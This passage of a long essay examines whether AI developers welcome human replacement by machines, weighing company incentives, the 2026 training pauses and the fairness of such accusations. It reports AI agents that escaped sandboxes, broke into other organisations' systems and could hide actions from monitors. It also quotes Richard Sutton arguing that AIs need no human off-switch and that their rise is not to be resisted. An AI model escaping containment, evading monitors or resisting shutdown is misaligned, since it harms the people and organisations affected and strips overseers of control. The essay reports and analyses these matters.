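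Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had hoped that dangerous abilities would be easy to recognise, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it had come to think that one company could not provide the strictest safeguards alone, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

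Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nevertheless argues mainly from competition. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

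Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in highly capable models but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will wait, but only for as long as it believes the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. These rules closely resemble the race model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

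It is less clear that Anthropic gave up a conviction. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy always had an escape clause. In the first version it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to cross one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also report its complaint that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

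The two researchers disliked the change at first and warmed to it later, largely because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge. They also note that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky, whose ties to effective altruism worried Hendrycks, led the work on the new version. Sceptics can fairly count this in their favour, because a man with firm views about the dangers of AI ended up arguing against a unilateral promise to stop.

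OpenAI is the other standard example. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns because it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit), which the nonprofit would no longer run. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

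OpenAI got only part of what it had proposed. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The change, completed that October, removed the caps on profit and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. Financial pressure moved OpenAI far from its original design, but state officials stopped it from going further. Profit therefore does not decide everything, because companies are constrained by the law as well as by investors and competitors.

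### The pauses of 2026

AI developers voluntarily stopped training several times in 2026, and we would not expect so many stops if competition kept every developer from slowing down. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), according to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

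During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several ways to do it. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Three days before resuming, it had halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

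In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and give safety work time to catch up, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published a second part that set out what the company would do by itself. It would delay pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to help build later ones. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects.

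Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that came from holding back models. He had already written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and so probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If that is accurate, no other act of restraint this year involved a bigger sacrifice, because a lead is what a company in a race should be least willing to give up.

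The evidence comes mostly from the companies, though. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, ten days before the share sale. The blogger does believe that Anthropic postponed something. Its October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would expose the company to legal trouble.

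A six-week delay is also little restraint for a company moving this fast. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Even with the delay, Anthropic is probably developing AI faster than it was in 2025.

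### Liability, security and the share price

The sceptics reply that pausing can be good business, and OpenAI's case fits this well. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Any of them might sue, and some might be customers. A chief executive who cared only about money would have had good reason to stop and fix the security, and so would one who hoped machines would replace humans. OpenAI restarted once it had made the fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its live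 systems, but they have not checked the repairs.

The shelved release is harder to explain by profit and competition, since OpenAI gave up sales of a new model while its rivals were still releasing theirs. But businesses have little use for an agent that does things nobody authorised, and releasing one after such a summer would invite lawsuits. OpenAI's stated reason, that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, could have come from either a worried researcher or a worried lawyer.

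Anthropic's November delay looks less like a response to liability. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, so an owner with no interest in humanity's future would protect them too. Self-interest explains the work on alignment less easily, though a well-behaved model is also easier to sell.

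Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record when it announced the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, was increasingly criticising it at the time. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, though some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to the Tech Trenches post. At the least, the delay did not frighten investors. But if Anthropic had aimed to make money from a reputation for caution, it would have done better to publicise the delay before selling its shares, rather than list it among the risk factors in its prospectus.

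Each of these explanations is plausible, but if profit explains both racing and pausing, the sceptics' theory no longer predicts anything. It also loses its premise that investors push every company the same way, since Anthropic's investors apparently didn't mind the pause. A sceptic who still wants to make the bold claim has to say in advance what a company moved by conviction would do differently. The obvious candidate is to keep waiting after waiting has become clearly expensive.

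Amodei has set up something close to that test. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. As long as the delay is shorter than Anthropic's lead over its rivals, it is what the race model and Anthropic's own policy would lead us to expect. If a rival overtakes Anthropic and it keeps waiting, that will be strong evidence against the bold claim.

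Amodei doesn't promise that much. In the November essay he rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason expresses strong enmity in the race model's sense, but it is a political conviction, not a claim about profit. Two chief executives with the same investors and lead could disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be, and they would then choose different levels of caution.

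He responds to the competition by asking for a law that binds every company. Governments or licensed testers would examine models and block the training or release of any that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic made a similar promise on its own but dropped it in February. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation, and by November its chief executive was doing so. He also proposes that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Roughly, he seems to think that one company can manage the shorter wait but that safety requires the longer one.

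Not everyone asks for rules so consistently. A September opinion piece in TechCentral.ie contrasts a call for international coordination by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, with Altman's presence at a meeting of G20 ministers where the US government was urging other countries to take a hands-off approach. Altman's attendance doesn't prove that he agreed with that approach. But a company that called for common rules in public and worked against them in private would be behaving as the sceptics expect, so its lobbying is better evidence than its essays.

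### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

Competition could make a company reckless even if none of its employees were. A company can lose no more than all its value, so destroying the world is financially no worse for it than going bankrupt. If it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by hurrying and a 10% chance of going bankrupt by waiting, hurrying is the better financial choice. Almost all its employees would prefer it to wait, since people can survive a bankruptcy, but the company may hurry anyway.

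Ordinary features of working life would be enough to produce this. The people most worried about AI may turn the job down, or leave when they feel that nobody listens, and their replacements will be less worried. If someone refuses a task on grounds of conscience, a colleague will probably do it, so refusing achieves little unless many people refuse together. Large companies divide up work and information, so few employees see the whole risk, and good pay makes it easier not to ask about it. Nobody has to design any of this, and an employee can sincerely believe that the world is safer with their company in the lead than with whichever company would replace it. Anthropic justified its new policy in much the same way.

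Events in September 2026 support some of this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, did not resign, but he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

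Marks's remark counts against the idea that companies simply filter out worried people. If he is right, the people with the most authority at AI companies are the most afraid of AI, and they are building it anyway. None of the three welcomes human extinction, and all have described it as the disaster to prevent. A critic who searched Anthropic for successionists might find none and still have good reason to worry about the company.

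Even if this argument is right, employees are not powerless. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and that the company did not release it. But they spoke up after a summer of break-ins, when the company had its own reasons to listen, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped the same model a year earlier.

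## The case that the charge is used to discredit opponents

A company can be reckless without employing any successionists, so critics can argue for controlling it without accusing anyone of successionism. Many make the accusation anyway, and sceptics think they do so because it works so well. Arguments about AI policy are normally about what a rule would do, such as whom it would burden or whether officials could enforce it. Saying that the rule's opponents want humans extinct shifts the argument to their character. Listeners who believe the accusation will discount whatever those opponents say next, even when it is true.

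People accused of welcoming human replacement can't easily defend themselves, because nobody can prove that he lacks a secret wish, and a liar would deny it too. Accusers also tend to apply the charge to everyone on one side. Someone may want faster AI because he hopes it will cure his mother, or oppose a bill because he thinks it is badly drafted, and critics will group him with people who think machines should replace humans.

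In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the journalist Chris Hedges openly moves from criticizing policy to criticizing character. He says the greatest risk is "not the technology itself but the military-contracting capitalists behind it", such as Altman and Musk, and goes on to speak of their "psychopathology". A company could adopt every safety rule its critics asked for and still not answer that complaint.

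### Hawley's transhumanists

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave one of the fullest versions of the charge at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. He said that money alone does not explain "the religious fervor of AI's loudest advocates" and attributed that fervor to transhumanism, which he described as contempt for ordinary people. The transhumanists' goal, he said, is to replace "the common" with something else, and that "means replacing common people".

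Most of Hawley's evidence comes from Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that mankind would "transcend himself" and that the universe was becoming conscious "in a few of us human beings". Hawley quotes no living transhumanist. The closest he comes is an unattributed boast that AI "will save the world", which matches the title of a 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen. That belief may be badly wrong, but it is not a call for the world to end.

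Hawley wanted to reserve driving, contracts and critical medical advice for humans, to let people sue companies that take their data, and to have the government inspect frontier AI systems. He also wanted to stop Congress from reviving a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected that summer. He undercut his own argument by saying that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If that is true, the boosters' beliefs don't matter, and he could have argued for the same laws without mentioning those beliefs.

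WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that he was far from the only speaker to attack transhumanism. Rachel Bovard, who helped to organise the conference, called it "an existential threat to human dignity straight from the mephitic boardrooms of hell". She defined it as the belief that technology can take human abilities beyond their present limits. By that definition, her charge also applies to a neurologist who hopes for a drug that improves healthy people's memories.

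Conservative outlets repeated the accusation. The Daily Signal put it in a headline, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, and The Blaze's *'Transhumanist goals'* linked the eugenicists of the 1950s to today's "tech overlords."

Not every conservative agreed with Hawley. In The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, a columnist called transhumanism a fringe notion and said that Hawley "needs a terrifying enemy to sell his version of populism", much as conservatives once used the fear of communism. This is the sceptics' position, stated plainly, but the columnist has an agenda too. He wants robots to do the work of migrants, and he thinks Hawley's limits on automation would help trade unions and let China win. He also attributes Hawley's view to a hidden motive, which is what he objects to when Hawley does it. His arguments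 about migration and China can be debated in the ordinary way, and they are the more useful part of his article.

### Sanders's billionaires

The most prominent accuser on the left is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. By April 2026 he had shifted his attacks from "oligarchs" in general to "AI oligarchs", according to New Statesman (2026). In September he announced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

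In October he made the case in an essay for The Atlantic, which the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises at length. Sanders wrote that the richest people in Silicon Valley are ready to let machines replace us as masters of the planet, and he offered statements from four of them:

- Altman's 2017 blog post gave humanity the choice of fading away or merging with machines, and Sanders reports both options fairly. The post shows that Altman would accept a changed species, but he preferred merging precisely because he did not want machines to displace us.
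- Amodei said that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious and that he is open to the possibility. This is a view about machines, and it does not tell us what he wants for people.
- Musk wrote the "biological bootloader" post, which does not say that people should disappear.
- Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, hesitated in 2025 when an interviewer asked whether he wanted humanity to survive. After a pause he reluctantly agreed that it should.

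Critics keep returning to Thiel's pause, the most unsettling of the four, but he did answer yes. Sanders also cites Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who, he says, has tried to persuade religious leaders, including the pope, that AI might be conscious. According to *مستقبل البشرية لا يجب أن يُترك في أيدي مليارديرات التكنولوجيا*, Shorouk News' Arabic-language report on a video in which Sanders makes the same case, Olah called for a world in which AI flourishes alongside humanity. That hope for coexistence may be naive, but Sanders used it as evidence of a wish to replace us.

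Other critics have gone further with Altman. According to the subheading of Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he "thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario". The article infers this from a blog post in which Altman wrote that two species that both want to dominate will fight, and that everyone should therefore want "one team". It reasons that a superintelligence can't become biological, so people would have to become digital, and digital people would no longer be our species. Altman does like the idea of uploading his own brain, which he told The New Yorker he would "love". But in the same blog post he said that merging might only mean electrodes, or becoming close friends with a chatbot. A critic may reasonably argue that Altman's hopes would end in extinction, but the subheading presents that conclusion as Altman's own opinion.

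Sanders and Hawley also both benefit from the two meanings of "replace", which can refer to taking people's jobs or to taking humanity's place. In an earlier article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders wrote that AI oligarchs "want to replace workers", and he could quote Amodei calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans". This is good evidence that companies want to sell machines that do people's jobs, which they do little to hide. But a company could automate every job in the country and people would still be there to buy its products. An audience that hears about both kinds of replacement in one speech may not notice when the speaker moves from the first to the far graver one. The confusion can also help the accused. When Altman wrote in May that OpenAI did not want to build "entities to replace them", The Nation took him to be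 calming people worried about layoffs, so his words are weaker evidence than they look about whether humanity will be replaced.

Sanders was not the only one to make the dispute personal. He wrote that Thiel had called Pope Leo XIV an agent of the Chinese communists after the pope warned in an encyclical that nothing should ever replace humanity.

### Accelerationists in their own words

Reporters and magazines make the charge less carefully than the senators do. In 2023 The New American published *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, sponsored by the John Birch Society, a hard-right American group. No policy was at stake. As evidence of this goal, the article quotes the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, neither of whom runs a technology company, and it takes both quotations from an article in Salon. Ord had written that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming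 "something beyond the humanity of today". He was discussing a transformation of human beings. Yet the article's targets had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Samuel's report in Vox was far more careful, but it too placed Andreessen and Garry Tan near the successionists on evidence that mostly shows they support rapid AI development.

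Andreessen argues for speed because he thinks it will save lives. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death which AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He also looked forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. That hope makes him unlikely to be a successionist, even if his critics are right that fast AI may kill everybody.

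Verdon's own words make him harder to defend. The e/acc notes advocate the spread and growth of intelligence, whatever it is made of, though they do not call for anyone to die. Critics are right that Verdon is indifferent to whether the future belongs to humans, but they are guessing when they say the same of every investor with "e/acc" in his profile.

Accelerationists make such attacks as well as receive them. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres quotes Andreessen's line about murder and says it implies that anyone who advocates slowing down is no better than a murderer. Andreessen was replying to people who want to prevent deaths. Calling their policy murder discredits them in the same way that calling an accelerationist an enemy of humanity does.

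### The same charge against the cautious

People who warn about AI face the accusation too. In the summer of 2026 a writer for the online magazine Public accused Anthropic of humanising its machines while "dehumanizing people". The writer cited Amodei's forecast that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" and his co-founder Jack Clark's remark that AI systems are "true creatures". The writer also cited a talk in which Chloe Lubinski, an Anthropic employee who works with religious and philosophical traditions, said that people would still find jobs in gardening, hospitality and personal care. The writer concluded that Anthropic considers such jobs worthless and holds an "anti-human" view.

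The quotations don't support the charge. Amodei was predicting what machines will be able to do, which doesn't imply a low opinion of people. The link to "anti-human" ideology rests largely on Lubinski's praise for Joanna Macy, an environmental thinker who opposed nuclear power. The writer also says that Anthropic dropped its safety commitment in February "without explanation", although the company published its reasons at length.

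Some of the criticism is fair. Workers who lose better jobs and crowd into care work would push down its already low wages. The writer also caught Amodei misdescribing an experiment. He said Claude decided it must be a "bad person", but the original research mentioned only bad behaviour. Neither criticism depends on the claim that Anthropic despises human beings, and the writer proposes no particular policy that the claim would support.

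In *Into What Anthropology?*, the Substack writer Courtenay Turner accuses both camps of belonging to a single project, with e/acc and Andreessen's manifesto as one arm and the AI safety movement as the other. Turner calls their dispute "a controlled disagreement inside a shared premise", the premise being that nobody can change where AI is heading. That description fits Eliezer Yudkowsky poorly. He is one of the founders of AI safety, and he wants governments to shut down the largest AI computing centres and would accept military strikes to enforce the shutdown.

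Torres (2026) makes a better-informed version of the charge in *AI Safety, Explained*, arguing that the ultimate aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are "broadly pro-extinctionist". The argument starts from Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for events that would prevent a vast posthuman civilisation. By that definition, never developing the technologies that could create posthumans would be an existential catastrophe. An "aligned" superintelligence is one that avoids existential catastrophe, so aligning AI, in the field's founding sense, means having it bring about a future that belongs to posthumans.

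This is a fair reading of the founding texts, and it explains why some early safety researchers did not ask for a ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that whole fields of research be given up, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky found unacceptable. But people can work on a problem without sharing the hopes of those who first described it. When the Anthropic researchers Hubinger and Coxon warned in September that AI could kill everyone, they were talking about people dying. Torres limits the claim to the field's traditional aims and says it needs an important qualification. But readers who remember only the word "pro-extinctionist" will probably apply it to anyone who works on AI safety.

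Torres's article in Salon is stronger because it relies on what people did. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who calls AI by far the biggest risk of this century, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Yudkowsky's conferences helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel, who gave them $1.85 million. Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to such people and "let someone else have the mic". Their record is a good reason to doubt their judgement, but the pause that some of them now want could still be a good idea. Hendrycks, who fears AI as much as anyone, has called for utilitarians to be treated as an insider threat, which is another case of one advocate of caution accusing others.

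People who would ban superintelligence and people who would deregulate it have both been accused of being against humanity, so the accusation doesn't help a voter choose between the two policies.

### Do the people who warn have something to sell?

Opponents of AI regulation counter that people spread fear of extinction because they benefit from it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, lists the incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. Companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, especially those that release their models openly. Founders can attract investors by implying that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be valuable. Warnings also bring attention, let companies and politicians pose as saviours, and create business for people who sell help with complying with new rules.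 Ng also describes a psychological mechanism in which someone gives a mild warning, receives praise, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it.

For years, most heads of the richest technology companies played down fear of AI, which is evidence against the theory that they profit from spreading it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". When California considered SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. The timing of Altman's statements also counts against the theory. He called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and began to play down the danger as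 the company grew.

A cynic can explain that too. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised safe AI, so voicing fear of AI may have helped Altman while he needed idealistic donors and staff, and become a nuisance once he needed ordinary investors. Amodei now wants a law that binds every company, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. The incentives Ng describes would lead us to expect both, but so would sincere worry.

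In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger called the theory that fears about AI are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false". He said researchers had these concerns for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but allowed that executives may at times exaggerate to promote their products. His testimony shows that the companies did not invent the fear, though not that every executive who repeats it is sincere.

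In the same answer, Krueger listed why people build AI despite the danger. Some expect that somebody else will do it if they don't, some want the money, and some "want to see humanity replaced by AI", which he called an "incredibly antisocial attitude". He therefore rejected one accusation about motives and made another, which is consistent if the evidence differs, and he did say that people in the industry had made many such comments in public. He also proposed controlling access to the chips that AI companies need, which would work equally well whether or not developers want humanity replaced.

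Ng ends his letter by saying that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so in arguments over policy "I would rather stick to the issues than to the personalities". He says this after listing discreditable motives himself, but he is right that people should usually argue this way.

### Four tests of a fair charge

A flat rule against discussing motives would go too far, though. When an executive asks the public to trust his company's own judgement, his values are part of what he is offering, and people may ask about them. An accusation of successionism is fair if it meets four conditions:

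1. The accuser quotes the accused accurately, including any preference or condition that he stated at the time.
2. The view has some bearing on the decision under discussion.
3. The accuser holds allies to the same standard.
4. The argument for the policy would still stand if the accusation turned out to be false.

Accurate quotation matters most when the case rests on a single phrase, as the case against Altman rests on "best-case scenario". A developer's views on human replacement are relevant to a dispute over who should control superintelligence, but not to one over, say, where to build data centres. Holding allies to the same standard is hard. Musk has told a court that Larry Page called him a speciesist, and Musk's own post about the bootloader has since exposed him to the same suspicion. The last condition protects the policy as well as the accused, since a law based on somebody's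 bad character loses its justification when he resigns.

Hawley's speech fails most of these conditions. His quotations from Huxley may be accurate, but they can't show what other people believe almost seventy years later. A wish to live forever has no bearing on whether states should be free to regulate chatbots that talk to children. Because he names no living transhumanist, nobody can check whether he would object to one in his own party's coalition. He meets the last condition, because truck drivers will lose or keep their jobs whatever Silicon Valley thinks of the human body, and parents have reason to want rules for chatbots even if every engineer is devoted to ordinary people. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025) presents the speech as a warning about transhumanism, but the speech's concrete proposals don't depend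 on that warning.

Sanders does better, because he quotes living people who control or fund AI companies, and his quotation from Altman includes the preference for merging. But only Musk's post and Thiel's hesitation bear on whether anyone would welcome our replacement, and both are ambiguous. The charge is relevant to Sanders's policy of taking decisions about superintelligence away from company leaders, since their attitude to human survival is a reason to worry about leaving those decisions with them.

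To be consistent, Sanders would have to make the same charge against supporters of a ban who share these transhumanist hopes. Yudkowsky wants to stop the race to superintelligence at least as much as Sanders does, but he has also written of a "glorious transhumanist future", so if transhumanism disqualifies Altman from having a say over AI, it disqualifies Yudkowsky too.

The case for the policy doesn't depend on the accusation. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, they argued mainly that AI needs to be controlled. In the statement from Sanders's office, Casar said that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that Congress should ban systems too powerful to control. Someone could vote for the bill on those grounds while believing that Altman loves humanity, or vote against it while believing he doesn't, because a badly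 designed ban might leave the technology to worse people.

Even an accusation that fails all four tests may be true. If a rival who wants a doctor's job accuses him of taking money from a drug company, the rival's ambition is a reason to check the bank records, but it does not show that the payments never happened. Similarly, Hawley's weak evidence does not show that the technology industry has no successionists, and the content of Druggan's posts at xAI does not depend on who quotes them.

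Misuse makes the accusation less informative. Suppose 5 in every 100 people on one side of a dispute are successionists, and critics accuse 90% of them and 60% of everyone else. Only about 7% of the people accused would then be successionists, so an accusation should hardly change anybody's mind. If the critics accused only 3% of everyone else, the figure would be about 61%. Careless accusations therefore help real successionists, who can point to the people wrongly accused and claim to be among them.

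## How many AI developers welcome replacement, and how much power they hold

An accusation of successionism carries more weight if successionists are common, and there are good reasons to think they aren't. One comes from David A. Price's October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay about technologists he called "Cheerful Apocalyptics", who would not much mind if AIs pushed humanity aside. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he had been used to dividing the field into optimists, who think aligning AI is no great problem, and doomers, who want to stop before it kills us. The third group surprised him. Yet in the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he calls theirs "a niche position in the AI world", though one with "influential believers". Essayists have an incentive to present a startling belief as a trend, so his calling it niche is some evidence that it is rare.

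Industry leaders also reject the idea in public. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". He also called it "lazy" for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. His objection to AIs running society presumably covers their replacing it too. Altman and Amodei have also issued denials.

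Such denials are weak evidence, because an executive who said he looked forward to human extinction would quickly lose staff and customers. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, or of AI that improves itself without limits. He said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but, as Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out, he did not say whether Meta was on it. In a separate post he defended Meta's record, saying it had delayed its Muse model by months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had urged every lab to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself.

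So Wang, like Altman, is taking a risk that he describes as bad. His post is still slightly better evidence of his views than a denial under questioning, because an executive who quietly hoped for a handover could have said nothing.

### Statements on the record

Collecting what people have said is the other way to judge how rare this view is. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis, reproduces Musk's first two posts about bootloaders, and Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) quotes the third. The table lists these posts with the other statements critics cite most, and gives each speaker's position at the time.

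| Date | Speaker and position then | What he said | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" | Expects succession and dislikes it |
| 2017 | Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator and co-chair of OpenAI | Humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", or merge with it | Wants to become posthuman |
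| April 2025 | Musk, owner of xAI | "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" | Expects succession |
| 2025 | Peter Thiel, investor and chairman of Palantir | Hesitated over whether the human race should survive, then said yes | Wants to become posthuman |
| 2025 | Michael Druggan, xAI employee | If a worthy successor killed everyone, we should "accept that fate" | Welcomes a worthy successor |
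| October 2025 | Richard Sutton, professor and start-up researcher | "I think it would be OK", if humans were holding the universe back | Welcomes succession on a condition |
| Reported 2026 | Unnamed researcher at a major AI company | "I'm okay with it" | Does not mind succession |
| October 2026 | Musk, head of the merged SpaceX and xAI | "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" | Disputed |

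Only Druggan and Sutton clearly welcome replacement, and neither could have released a frontier model. Musk and Altman have that power, but their statements are ambiguous or suggest a different hope.

How much some of these quotations prove depends on when the person spoke and what job they held. Altman wrote about merging when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory and his main job was running a startup accelerator; he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. His remark was closer to a blogger's speculation about the distant future than to a plan announced by the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, which is how a reader today may take it. Critics can fairly reply that he has never withdrawn his preference for merging and now has far more power to pursue it.

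Thiel hesitated when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether he wanted the human race to endure. Critics read this as reluctance to say that people should exist at all. A kinder explanation is that Thiel, who went on to talk about transforming the mortal body into an immortal one, may have been unsure whether immortals would still belong to the human race. Torres would say that this uncertainty is the problem. The pause shows that Thiel wants people to change radically, but it is poor evidence that he wants machines to replace them.

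### Sutton

Richard Sutton is the best-known person to have explicitly welcomed succession. He teaches at the University of Alberta, and in March 2025 he won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for helping to develop reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. AI companies now use the method to train their most advanced models.

Price first noticed Sutton through a post on X in which Sutton asked, in effect, why an AI smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful than them. When they spoke, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought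 our extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

The comparison with children fails on the point Price was pressing. Parents don't want the button, both because they love their child and because hardly any child grows up able to kill everybody. Even so, societies keep police and prisons for grown children who become dangerous. A parent who learned his son was planning a massacre would not object to someone stopping him, and nobody would accuse that parent of wanting a slave.

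Sutton has made similar remarks in several places, so the one Price reported was not a slip. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to *What is the future of AI alignment*, a report on another talk by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that people should not resist their rise. He also suggested that AIs held in an inferior status might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". The closing chapter of his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "Succession to AI".

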